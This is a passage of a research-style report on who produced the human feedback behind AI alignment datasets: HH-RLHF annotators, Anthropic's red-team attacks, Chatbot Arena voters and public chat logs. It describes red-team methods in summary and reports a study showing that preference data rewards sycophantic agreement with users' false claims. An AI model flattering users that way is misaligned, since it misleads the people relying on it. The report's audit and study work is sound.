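The measurement is open to dispute. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models questions from a United States census survey and found that the order and labels of the answers governed the responses. Many models favoured whichever answer was labelled A. Once the researchers randomised the order, the models tended to choose all answers about equally often. Such a model will seem to represent whichever group is most evenly divided, which is a serious problem for fine comparisons between groups. This less clearly explains the results for text-davinci-003, which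 chose its answers with near-total certainty, and Santurkar and colleagues report that their results held when they changed the order of the answers. Neither study establishes what the models would write in an ordinary conversation.

Later experiments suggest that the people who write demonstrations may matter more than those who rank replies. *Value Drifts* tracked the positions that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models took on 550 contentious questions during training. Supervised fine-tuning largely set these positions, often very early. Training on two popular preference datasets then changed them much less, because the preferred and rejected replies differed mostly in style and seldom in the values they expressed. However, PPO training on one dataset raised the share of supportive replies on climate change by 20 percentage points. When the researchers paired replies that took opposite sides, DPO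 changed the models' positions substantially, but PPO still hardly did.

Skewed rankings can have little effect if the candidate replies all express similar values. For InstructGPT, the small team of annotators who ranked the replies also wrote demonstrations, and most of the replies came from models already trained on those demonstrations. The team may therefore have had as much influence through its demonstrations as through its rankings.

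The base model also contributes values. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama and Gemma, two families of open models, on the same comparisons. They scored single-word answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama versions gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and the Gemma versions to words about love and relationships. The researchers found the same difference in the models before any preference training. Training on more comparisons reduced the difference, but it took roughly 100,000 or more to mitigate it. With a third family, Qwen, a gap remained even after 100,000.

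Every judgement in that experiment was the same for both families, so the annotators cannot explain the difference. Even a perfectly representative team would therefore not guarantee a representative model. To isolate the annotators' effect, a developer would have to keep the base model, prompts and candidate replies fixed and change only the annotators.

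## Anthropic's 2022 comparisons and red-team attacks

In 2022, Anthropic released two datasets that other developers have since reused. The first, HH-RLHF, contains preference comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) explains how the company collected them. The second contains 38,961 transcripts of people trying to provoke harmful output. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) documents these attacks, many of which also supplied harmlessness comparisons for HH-RLHF.

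OpenAI had taken most of the prompts for InstructGPT's reward model from customers and asked annotators to judge the replies. Anthropic's annotators judged replies to prompts they had written themselves, so they could not misread a prompt's intention. But every request came from someone paid to think of one, so the sample contains no customer requests.

### Two tasks in one chat window

An annotator typed a message, saw two replies and picked one, and the conversation continued from that reply. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. For the helpfulness data, annotators asked for advice or help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to make the model misbehave and chose the more harmful reply. Training then treats the reply they did not choose as the preferred one, although they had judged it only to be less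 harmful than the other.

Annotators also marked how strongly they preferred their choice. Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. They collected the data in three batches as their models improved.

| Source of the candidate replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| An early assistant, before any training on preferences | 44,000 | 42,000 |
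| The same assistant, with a reward model picking from several attempts (usually 16) | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models trained by reinforcement learning, updated about weekly | 22,000 | 0 |

About 95% of the harmlessness comparisons therefore involve replies from the earliest and weakest assistant. If it could not decline a request well, the annotators had no good refusal to choose.

### Recruitment by quality of writing

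Bai and colleagues began with US-based workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, who held the site's "Masters" qualification. They also tried MTurk's general and international workers but found the quality considerably lower. They based this on spot checks rather than a systematic study, so they had little evidence for excluding workers outside the US.

About 20 workers produced roughly 80% of the early data. The researchers read these workers' conversations for sophistication and variety, and kept a list of people to continue working with. They vetted Upwork freelancers similarly. The resulting "select" group of about 30 people regularly received the high-priority tasks, while a larger pool from MTurk mainly did red-teaming. The researchers thus chose the select group partly because its members' written English impressed them, which may favour some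 dialects and kinds of schooling over others.

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic did not screen annotators by their agreement with researchers. Bai and colleagues expected people who wrote well to judge well. They tried having annotators review one another's conversations, but people who raised difficult subjects often got lower agreement scores. Selecting for agreement would have put those people at a disadvantage.

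When the researchers later checked about 320 comparisons, they agreed with the annotators on about 63%. Bai and colleagues call this poor compared with OpenAI's projects, and chance would give 50%. The largest reward model, trained on the annotators' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the annotators did. This may be because training on many people's labels averages out individual mistakes. If so, some of the disagreement was noise. The sample is too small to settle this, since the standard error is nearly 3 percentage points.

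With agreement this low, it is hard to see the annotators as copying the designers' judgement, the role Coyne calls extension. Bai and colleagues instead let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" largely as they saw fit, hoping to benefit from diverse data and the wisdom of the crowd. The annotators' role was therefore closer to giving evidence about people's views, so it matters who they were.

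### Who answered the surveys

Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 US-based workers for the red-team attacks, 307 through MTurk and 17 through Upwork, and 115 of them completed a demographic survey. Bai and colleagues report the same survey figures for their larger pool, alongside those for 28 select workers.

| | Red-team pool (115 answers) | Select group (28 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| White or Caucasian | 94 (82%) | 19 (68%) |
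| Black or African American | 10 (9%) | 1 (4%) |
| Asian | 3 (3%) | 3 (11%) |
| Hispanic, Latino or Spanish | 1 (1%) | 1 (4%) |
| College or graduate degree | 74 (64%) | 20 (71%) |
| Aged 55 or over | 18 (16%) | 0 |

In their text, Ganguli and colleagues put the share with at least a college degree at 66%, against 32.9% in the US census. They describe white people as only slightly over-represented, at 79% against 75.8%. (Their own table gives the slightly different figures of 64.3% and 81.7%.)

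The comparison with the census may hide an over-representation of white people, because the two sources treat ethnicity differently. The census counts Hispanic origin separately from race, so its 75.8% white share includes white Hispanic people. The survey listed "Hispanic" as an alternative to "White", and only one of the 115 respondents chose it, although Hispanic people were about 19% of the US population. Some Hispanic respondents may have chosen "White" instead. If none did, the survey's white share should be compared with the non-Hispanic white share of the population, about 59%, and white people were heavily over-represented.

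Nearly two-thirds of the red-team pool did not answer the survey, and those who did may differ from the rest. The survey was anonymous, so Ganguli and colleagues could not connect anyone's background with the attacks they wrote. The percentages count each respondent once, but a few people wrote most of the attacks in the dataset.

### What counted as harmful

Ganguli and colleagues left "harmful" undefined because they considered it complex and subjective, so the labels reflected the annotators' own judgement. The instructions still gave some direction by asking people to make the assistant say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things" and listing a few example topics. Separate advice to the select group suggested treating confident factual errors as harmful too, so the two groups may have had different ideas of harm.

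To find out what the attacks were about, the researchers had Upwork workers tag 1,000 transcripts, or about 3% of the dataset, with up to two of 20 topics each. The five most frequent tags were:

1. discrimination and injustice
2. hate speech and offensive language
3. violence and incitement
4. non-violent unethical behaviour, such as lying and cheating
5. bullying and harassment

Three of the five largely concern prejudice and insults, which fits the wording of the instructions. Child abuse, self-harm, trafficking, terrorism and animal abuse were less common. The researchers had encouraged annotators to stay within their own tolerance for upsetting material, which was a sensible protection but probably reduced coverage of the topics people find hardest to face. Many transcripts were tagged "other", which suggests that the list of topics was incomplete.

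The tagged sample is not proportional to the whole dataset. Half of it came from 17,739 attacks on one model and half from 3,081 attacks on another, so a transcript from the smaller set was nearly six times as likely to be included. Attacks on the other ten models were excluded.

Three reviewers also read the transcripts and rated the success of each attack from 0 to 4. They and the original attacker often disagreed about whether the model had said something bad. Agreement among the four, measured with Fleiss's kappa, was 0.32, where 0 means people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 means they always agree. Reducing the scale to success or failure raised kappa to 0.49, and leaving out the attacker raised it to 0.55.

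### Pay and repetition

MTurk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations. Ganguli and colleagues estimated that people could finish at least two sets an hour, earning $15 to $19. Someone who finished four would earn twice as much, so workers could raise their hourly pay by spending less thought on each attack. Upwork workers received at least $20 an hour regardless of how many attacks they completed.

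Some annotators responded by writing fill-in templates. In Ganguli and colleagues' example, the annotator asks for an insulting term and changes only the target and the first letter. With 20 targets and 26 letters, this template would produce 520 prompts. They would count as 520 attacks in the dataset but provide little more evidence of what people consider harmful than a single prompt would.

The researchers found no attacks that asked the model to write malicious code, although its training data had included code. In their own informal tests, they found successful kinds of attack that the annotators had not tried. They also did not know whether the annotators could tell a dangerous answer from a useless one on subjects such as weapons and chemistry.

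### The effective number of contributors

About 50 of the roughly 300 workers supplied about 80% of the attacks. A dataset like this has more variety behind it than the work of 50 people but less than 300 equal contributors would provide. The effective number of contributors measures where it falls between the two. If contributor i supplied a share pᵢ of the data, it is

n_eff = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_N²).

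If N people contribute equally, each share is 1/N and the formula gives N. If one person does everything, it gives 1.

The published figures do not include each person's share, but they allow an estimate. Suppose that work was even within each group. Each of the 50 prolific workers then supplied 0.8/50, or 1.6% of the attacks, and each of the other 250 supplied 0.2/250, or 0.08%. The effective number is

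1 / (0.8²/50 + 0.2²/250) = 1 / (0.0128 + 0.00016) ≈ 77.

Any unevenness within the groups lowers the effective number. If ten of the 50 supplied half of that group's attacks, for example, it would fall to about 50.

The early comparison data was even more concentrated. About 20 workers supplied 80% of it, so the effective number of workers was at most 20/0.8², or about 31, however many people supplied the remaining 20%.

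When each person judges consistently but people differ from one another, the standard error depends on the effective number of contributors rather than the number of attacks. If half of the population considers swearing harmful and the annotators are a random sample of it, treating the 38,961 attacks as independent would give a standard error of about a quarter of a percentage point for the share in the dataset. With 77 effective contributors, the standard error is 5.7 points, more than twenty times as large. Even this is optimistic, because recruiting through MTurk adds an error that more contributors would not remove.

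The concentration of attacks among 77 workers matters less for claims about the range of harms the dataset covers than for claims about averages. The 250 less prolific workers still wrote about 7,800 attacks, any of which may contain a harm that nobody else thought of, so the dataset covers more than the ideas of 77 people. But those 250 people have only a fifth of the weight in a reward model trained on all the data, so a harm that only they recognised will have little influence on it.

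OpenAI had limited each InstructGPT customer to about 200 prompts. If the same limit applied here, and again assuming even work, the 50 prolific workers would drop from about 623 attacks each to 200. The dataset would shrink by more than half, to about 17,800 attacks, but the effective number of workers would rise from 77 to about 141. Developers can still impose this limit because the released attacks include an anonymous identifier for each worker. Ganguli and colleagues accounted for prolific workers when comparing how easily attacks succeeded against different models, and their main results held, but this adjustment does not broaden the range of people behind the attacks.

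### What the preferred replies contain

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues published the first external audit of a preference dataset in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024). They read a random tenth of the preferred replies in the harmlessness data, about 4,200. Accepting the annotators' ideas of harm, they checked only how the model handled each request. The model declined or explained the problem in 11.8% of the replies. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for instance by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and were preferred because the alternative was worse.

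How much this matters depends on the training method. Even when both replies are bad, a reward model can still learn which is worse. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies is riskier because it teaches the model to imitate them, including the nonsensical and abusive ones.

The audit also found that leaving harm undefined had led to prompts ranging from violent crime to an innocent question about alphabet soup. The dataset does not record severity, so a comparison about the soup has as much influence on training as one about violent crime.

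References to social groups were uneven too. "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmlessness data, and "American", "old" and "young" in the helpfulness data. A model could learn that a mention of Muslims is itself a reason to refuse. Chehbouni and colleagues tested three small, older models that had no extensive safety training of their own, and found that training on the dataset can make a model refuse harmless requests more often for some groups than for others. The dataset also needed ordinary requests that mention the same groups, such as a question about cooking for Ramadan.

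### Value Imprint

An audit can also examine which values a dataset expresses. For *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) built a taxonomy of values from 120 articles, most of them in philosophy and ethics journals. They assigned each article a main value and grouped these values into seven categories. Five coders then assigned one category to each of 6,501 randomly sampled items from HH-RLHF.

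| Value | Share of items |
|---|---|
| Information seeking, for immediate use | 36.96% |
| Wisdom and knowledge, for deeper understanding | 30.75% |
| Duty and accountability | 9.52% |
| Civility and tolerance | 7.61% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.09% |
| Well-being and peace | 5.94% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.12% |

Obi and colleagues conclude that the data favours useful information over social and civic values, and worry that 203 items about justice and rights are too few to cover so broad a subject. The worry is reasonable, but the percentages largely describe what people asked about, so an item's category is a poor guide to whether the reply upholds the value in the category's name. A question about where to get a flu vaccination counts as information seeking, and a question about buying a slave counts as justice. In one civility item, the preferred reply goes along with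 a request to make society worse for women.

The first two categories together make up 68% of the items, and helpfulness comparisons make up about 73% of HH-RLHF. These large shares may mostly reflect how many comparisons of each kind Anthropic collected.

Obi and colleagues also trained a classifier on the hand-coded items and applied it to the whole dataset. The preferred and rejected replies had almost identical profiles, with wisdom and knowledge at 33.84% and 33.71%, and justice and rights at 1.76% in both. This similarity doesn't show that the annotators' choices carried no values, because the classifier may not have processed the part that differed in longer conversations. Each pair shares the same conversation up to the final reply, and the classifier processed at most 128 tokens (words or pieces of words).

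After several rounds of discussion and practice, the five coders agreed well on a set of 200 items, scoring 0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 1 is perfect agreement. They came from India, Nigeria, Pakistan and the United States, but all belonged to one university in the American Midwest. Their agreement is evidence that a trained team can apply the categories consistently, but not that another team would have chosen the same categories. Obi and colleagues acknowledge that their taxonomy is mainly Western, that many items express several values, and that a different taxonomy could give a different picture.

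### Reuse in later safety data

By late 2024, more than 1,000 papers had cited the HH-RLHF paper, and developers had used the dataset to train more than 200 models, according to Chehbouni and colleagues. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic still started from models trained on the human helpfulness comparisons, but it replaced the human harmlessness judgements with those of a model that follows written principles.

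Later developers have reused parts of the data. The 2026 Rufus-Air recipe discards the human labels but keeps the prompts, so it still depends on what the annotators chose to ask. In *AURORA-M*, Nakamura, Mishra and colleagues (2024) made 5,000 safety instruction examples for a model covering English, Finnish, Hindi, Japanese and Vietnamese. They did this partly by filtering existing human preference data on harmlessness, then had people review and edit the replies. The instructions remained mostly English.

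Bai and colleagues wanted to test a training method and said they did not aim to define or prescribe what "helpful" and "harmless" mean. A few dozen fluent American writers may well have been enough for that test, but they are a much weaker basis for deciding what a public chatbot should refuse.

Newer datasets are often harder to check. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed the documentation of six model families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. Developers' main aims were still helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, but they gave limited detail on how they selected and trained annotators. In recent documents, they did not disclose how they had collected human feedback.

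## Chatbot Arena and the use of public chat logs

Developers can also collect alignment data without hiring anyone, either from volunteers who write and judge replies or from users of a free chatbot whose host keeps the conversations. The contributors are then people who hear about a website and decide to use it. OpenAI drew on a similar group when it took InstructGPT's prompts from its customers, but it kept those prompts private. Several public collections show what such users ask, and Chatbot Arena also shows which replies they prefer.

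### Volunteers and free chatbots

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes how more than 13,500 volunteers wrote prompts, played the part of the assistant and ranked one another's replies. They earned points and places on a leaderboard. Replies that other volunteers ranked highly earned extra points, which gave people a reason to write what the rest of the group liked. People wrote about 95% of the 161,443 messages, so most of the candidate replies came from humans.

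Of the 270 contributors who answered the project's survey on Discord, 89.1% were male, and the median age was 26. They made up only about 2% of the volunteers, and Kilcher and colleagues expect that active contributors were more likely to answer. But active contributors also matter most to the dataset, since a small number of them supplied a large part of it. Spanish was the second most common language after English because well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning had publicised the project.

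Chat logs record conversations that people had for their own purposes. ShareGPT was a website where people posted ChatGPT conversations to get a page they could share with others, so dull or embarrassing exchanges were less likely to be included.

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built the *WildChat* dataset by offering free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Users needed no account but had to agree twice that the researchers could publish their conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024, this produced about 1.04 million conversations from 204,736 internet (IP) addresses. The United States accounted for 21.6% of users' addresses, Russia for 15.6%, mainland China for 10.0% and Hong Kong for 4.6%. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in the last three places. They may make up 30% of the total because the free service was most useful to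 people who could not easily get access elsewhere.

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains one million conversations from 210,479 IP addresses, collected between April and August 2023 on the website of LMSYS, the research organisation that created Chatbot Arena. Visitors could use 25 models without paying or registering, and consented by accepting the terms of use. Nearly half of the conversations were with Vicuna-13B because it was the site's default model.

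Zhao and colleagues compared the languages of all four collections, counting each exchange within a conversation separately.

| Language | OpenAssistant | ShareGPT | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 56.0% | 92.4% | 78.0% | 52.9% |
| Spanish | 17.6% | 0.3% | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| Russian | 10.3% | 0.0% | 2.8% | 11.6% |
| Chinese | 4.1% | 0.2% | 2.5% | 13.4% |
| All others | 12.1% | 7.2% | 14.4% | 19.4% |

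These labels don't identify dialect, but the differences are large given that the collections were made at about the same time and all came from people talking to, or writing for, a chatbot.

The topics differ just as much. In a sample of 1,000 English WildChat conversations, 61.9% asked for help with writing and only 6.7% concerned code, while most questions in LMSYS-Chat-1M were about coding and software. The two teams classified topics differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but *WildVis* (2024), a tool for exploring both logs, shows the same contrast. It revealed a cluster of WildChat conversations in which people wrote prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and a cluster about chemistry in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Zhao and colleagues had warned that a chatbot on Hugging Face might attract too many programmers, but their own count suggests that it attracted many people who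 wanted stories and pictures.

### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into scores

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, opened in April 2023. A visitor types any prompt and sees replies from two anonymous models. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one reply, a tie, or "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names. Voters judge replies to their own prompts, as Anthropic's annotators did, but they receive no pay and no instructions about what makes a reply good.

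Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, explain how these votes become a ranking. Each model m has a score ξ_m, and the probability that it beats model k is

P(m beats k) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_k − ξ_m)).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, and it has the same form as the loss used to train InstructGPT's reward model. A reward model scores each reply to each prompt, while Arena gives each model one score for all its replies. If model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, the difference in ξ is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The site publishes scores on the scale used for chess ratings, where that difference is about 70 points.

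Arena shows some pairs of models more often than others, because votes on closely matched models are more informative than votes on mismatched ones. To compensate, Chiang and colleagues divide each vote's weight by the probability that the site would show that pair, so a pair doesn't gain influence over the scores by appearing more often.

The formula has no such weight for voters or prompts. Suppose that programmers choose model A over model B 70% of the time and everyone else does so 40% of the time. If programmers cast two-thirds of the votes, A wins 60% and leads by 70 points. If they cast a tenth of the votes, A wins 43% and trails by about 49 points. The ranking reverses even though only the mix of voters has changed.

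### The released votes

LMSYS has released several Arena datasets. An early one contained 33,000 conversations with votes from 13,383 users, and a later one contained about 100,000 votes with their conversations. Companies whose models appear on the site can also collect the prompts users send to those models.

Zheng and colleagues tested whether the conversations were useful for training. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2 on 39,000 replies from open models that users had voted for, and another on 45,000 conversations with OpenAI and Anthropic models, regardless of votes. The first copy scored 5.86 on MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 grades replies out of 10, and the second scored 6.03. The comparison is not quite even, because the higher-scoring copy was trained on 33 million tokens and the other on 19 million. But the result is what one would expect if the voters had picked the better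 of two mediocre replies, as Anthropic's annotators often had to do.

To check the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students at the University of California, Berkeley, to judge a sample of Arena's battles (contests between two models). The students looked up facts before choosing. They agreed with the original voters on 73% to 83% of battles and with each other on 79% to 90%. Most votes therefore reflect some care. The test does not show whether people outside universities and technology companies would have chosen the same replies.

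### Who votes, and when

By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes, fewer than three each on average. Influence is probably less concentrated than in Anthropic's red-team data, though we can't tell from an average how much the heaviest users contributed. Chiang and colleagues expected the users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models, but had no survey to confirm this.

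Later releases describe the battles in detail but include almost nothing about the voters. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses a public log of 1.8 million battles that ends in August 2024. For each battle, the log records the models, vote, time, language, text lengths and several labels for the kind of prompt. The only information about the voter is a scrambled identifier based on the internet address, so one person with a phone and a laptop may appear as two voters, and a whole office may appear as one.

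The identifiers make it possible to follow voters over time. Chen and colleagues looked at pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1% over the whole period. It also rose among individual voters, by 1.90 points a month, so harsher newcomers cannot fully explain the increase. Newcomers were also harsher from their first vote, apparently because better models had raised everyone's expectations.

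The stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed flat in 2024, but the meaning of labels such as "acceptable" changed between 2023 and 2024. Comparisons are therefore safer to reuse than absolute ratings, and an alignment dataset that contains absolute ratings needs a date, as the Brown corpus does.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of Chatbot Arena prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. Chinese reached 16.4% in March 2024, when the site introduced a Chinese leaderboard that briefly changed who was voting, and fell back to 6.2% by January 2025.

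### The dispute over unequal access

Singh and colleagues also examined how Arena treats the companies that submit models. Their audit covers 2 million battles and 243 models, mostly from January 2024 to April 2025. The researchers disclose that many of them work at Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard.

Singh and colleagues found that some models appeared far more often than others. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the maximum for a model from the small company Reka was 3.3%. Developers whose models appear more often get more prompts and votes to learn from. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%.

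Companies could also test unreleased models on the site and publish only the score of the one they released. Singh and colleagues counted 27 such models from Meta in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Choosing the highest of many scores biases the result upward even if the models are identical, because each score is partly luck. If 27 identical models each had a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

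Singh and colleagues submitted the same model to Chatbot Arena twice. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers also ran a simulation, for which they report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena pointed out that the simulated gains depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ, and that the two identical models' scores were within each other's margins of error. It estimated that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, equivalent to winning 51.6% of votes instead of 50%, and that the advantage disappears as new votes arrive. It said that any company may test several variants under a policy public since March 2024. LMArena shows the best models more often to make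 the site more pleasant to use.

LMArena also rejected the claim that open models received only 8.8% of the data and gave the figure as 40.9%. The two sides differ mainly about what counts as open. Singh and colleagues put fully open-source models at 8.9% and open-weight models at 29.7%, which together make 38.6%.

LMArena has the better argument about the bias from luck, since fresh votes do correct it. But the variants a company tests usually differ in substance, and then the company is choosing the one that Arena's voters like best. LMArena sees this as helping companies find their best models, but the voters' favorite is best for everybody only if their tastes match those of the people who will use the model. The programmer Simon Willison objected that an early reply from LMArena had not addressed this selection and that the unpublished scores would have been useful to the public. LMArena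 later promised to mark some scores as provisional, but it still publishes results only for publicly available models.

Singh and colleagues also trained three versions of a model with different amounts of Arena data. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, the version without Arena data beat a Llama model 23.5% of the time, and the version with 70% Arena data beat it 49.9% of the time. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell slightly. LMArena replied that a language model had judged Arena-Hard, so the result is not evidence about human votes. MMLU is also a poor comparison because it mainly tests knowledge that fine-tuning seldom adds. Still, the experiment suggests that a company with more Arena prompts can prepare better for similar prompts. This is easier because many prompts recur. Among those Cohere received between November 2024 and April 2025, removing duplicates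 and near-duplicates within each month cut the total by a fifth on average.

### Natural proportions in a self-selected frame

A chat log is a sample of what one site's users produced. Nobody decided how many poems or tax questions it should contain, so the mix reflects how people used the site. The users are self-selected, however, because they chose whether to visit.

The main advantage of such logs is that the requests are real. Zhao and colleagues give examples that a paid annotator would be unlikely to invent. One user typed "buying a car from a junkyard that hasnt ran since 1975" without saying what they wanted to know. Another mixed Chinese and English in a single question about writing a paper. A third asked whether it is wrong to feel depressed and, in the next message, asked for a web page that splits a bill. Logs preserve the misspellings, half-explained requests and sudden changes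 of subject that are part of how people talk to chatbots, whereas annotators who have to think of a task usually write a complete and tidy one.

WildChat covers only part of how people use AI. It has no conversations from office software, paid coding assistants or the ChatGPT app, although *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) describes it as covering "the full range of how people actually use AI". That study also used only English conversations and left out those labelled adversarial or explicit. Some of WildChat's traffic may not be conversation. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which uses a later version with several million conversations, stops at September 2024 to avoid most of a surge in non-conversational activity. One cleaning step removed 677,000 conversations from 3,099 addresses.

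People who are testing the models also distort the data. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) treats the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M as evaluation sessions, in which people probe and compare models and often begin with hostile or explicit prompts. Singh and colleagues cite an analysis of the 33,000 early Arena conversations that found dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. They suggest that Arena's users, who are disproportionately developers, also ask too many puzzles, such as how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". A person who asks this wants to know whether the model can count, so the vote records how well it did on that test.

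Sampling chat logs in their natural proportions also yields very little material on rare but grave situations. An automatic filter flagged 863 of the million conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M for self-harm, so a random sample of 1,000 would have a 42% chance of containing none of them. The filter misses cases, and some of the conversations it flags are probably fiction or attempts to provoke the model. But people in a crisis have little reason to visit a site for comparing two replies and voting. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that their study measured helpfulness and overlooked safety. A developer who needs such conversations has to sample them separately, probably from another source.

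Finally, no one can correct the sample without knowing who is in it. WildChat records a country and, where possible, a state. LMSYS-Chat-1M records less, as *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) notes. None of these logs includes age, sex, education or occupation. Pollsters who interview too many young men can give their answers less weight, but Arena's operators cannot tell which votes came from young men. The votes are evidence of what visitors to the site prefer, but without demographic data the voters could not have what Coyne calls authority, which requires a random or representative group.

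### The claims people make in three datasets

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users when it should not. They compared Chatbot Arena with Anthropic's HH-RLHF and with Community Alignment, a newer dataset in which annotators from five countries choose among four replies. They used a language model to find conversations in which the user makes a claim, then sorted the claims by subject. One conversation can count under several subjects.

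| What the user makes a claim about | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 86.4% | 91.7% | 59.4% |
| The user's own actions or work | 63.9% | 47.9% | 69.4% |
| Morals or relationships | 18.1% | 12.6% | 30.2% |
| The user's view of themselves | 9.8% | 13.3% | 37.0% |
| The nature of AI | 8.9% | 6.2% | 2.8% |

A reward model trained on Arena would get relatively few examples of people describing what kind of person they are, while one trained on Community Alignment would get many. The percentages are shares of the conversations that contain a claim, not of each whole dataset. Arena also has the largest proportion of users who seem hostile to disagreement, and it has more false claims than HH-RLHF.

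Bhattacharjee and colleagues then took the share of pairs in which the preferred reply agreed with the user more than the other reply did, and subtracted the share in which it agreed less. The result was 10.6 percentage points for HH-RLHF, 8.6 for Arena and 1.5 for Community Alignment. Community Alignment's figure is lower partly because the two replies were equally agreeable in 70% of its pairs. Excluding ties, the preferred reply was more agreeable in about 59% of pairs in both HH-RLHF and Arena, and in 52% in Community Alignment.

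The datasets differ more sharply on some kinds of claim than they do on average. When a user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the margin in favour of agreement was 23.4 points in Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Arena's margin was also larger on consequential matters than on trivial ones (16.3 points against 7.8), whereas HH-RLHF's was smaller (2.9 against 12.5). Arena's voters judge replies to their own claims and may like to hear that they are right. HH-RLHF's annotators also wrote their own prompts, but they were doing a job and may have cared less about the answer.

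The comparison cannot establish that explanation, because the three datasets differ in their prompts, candidate replies, instructions and annotators. To separate these causes, a researcher would have to show the same replies to Arena's visitors and to people recruited in another way. Whatever the cause, training on comparisons from Arena would reward agreement with a mistaken moral claim much more strongly than training on comparisons from Community Alignment.

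## Which English: American spelling and African American English in open datasets

In a chat log such as WildChat, the label "English" does not distinguish a user in Houston from one in Lagos or Singapore. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, counted American and British forms in 21 public alignment datasets and found that American forms were more common in every one. Whether this is a bias depends on what the datasets should have matched. African American English and Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, pose a harder problem because they are almost absent from this kind of data, and not all speakers of African American English want a chatbot to use it.

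### Counting American and British forms

Nayeem and Rafiei compiled 1,813 pairs of equivalent forms. Some differ in spelling, such as verbs in -ize and -ise, and others in vocabulary. If a dataset contains the American form f_Am times and the British form f_Br times, the American share is

f_Am / (f_Am + f_Br).

A dataset with "organize" 300 times and "organise" 100 times would have an American share of 75%. In the 11.6 million samples across the 21 datasets, the researchers found 28.9 million occurrences of forms on their list, of which 76.17% were American.

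| Kind of data | Occurrences | American share |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions with replies | 16,348,769 | 75.95% |
| Mixtures of instruction tasks | 6,578,816 | 71.77% |
| Chat demonstrations | 1,204,637 | 84.35% |
| Instruction data with human feedback | 61,030 | 83.08% |
| Preference data | 4,168,689 | 80.47% |
| Feedback for reward models | 77,332 | 84.72% |
| Safety feedback | 242,377 | 83.48% |
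| Safety preferences | 178,469 | 86.86% |

American spellings account for 80.94% of occurrences in preference, reward-model and safety data combined. The overall figure doesn't show this, because instructions and task mixtures supply 79% of all occurrences and safety data only 1.5%. Among individual datasets, the lowest share was 65.29%, in Databricks Dolly 15k, whose instructions were written by people. The highest was 89.72%, in WizardLM EvolInstruct v2, for which a language model rewrote instructions to make them harder. Models may use American spelling more often than people do, but two datasets are too few to establish that.

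The same researchers audited six pretraining corpora, reporting spelling and vocabulary separately.

| Pretraining corpus | American share, spelling | American share, vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Book Corpus | 86.81% | 75.00% |
| Wikipedia | 72.94% | 61.43% |
| Common Crawl (C4) | 75.12% | 67.00% |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 77.34% | 68.35% |
| RedPajama (sample) | 76.03% | 66.05% |
| Dolma (sample) | 77.30% | 67.77% |

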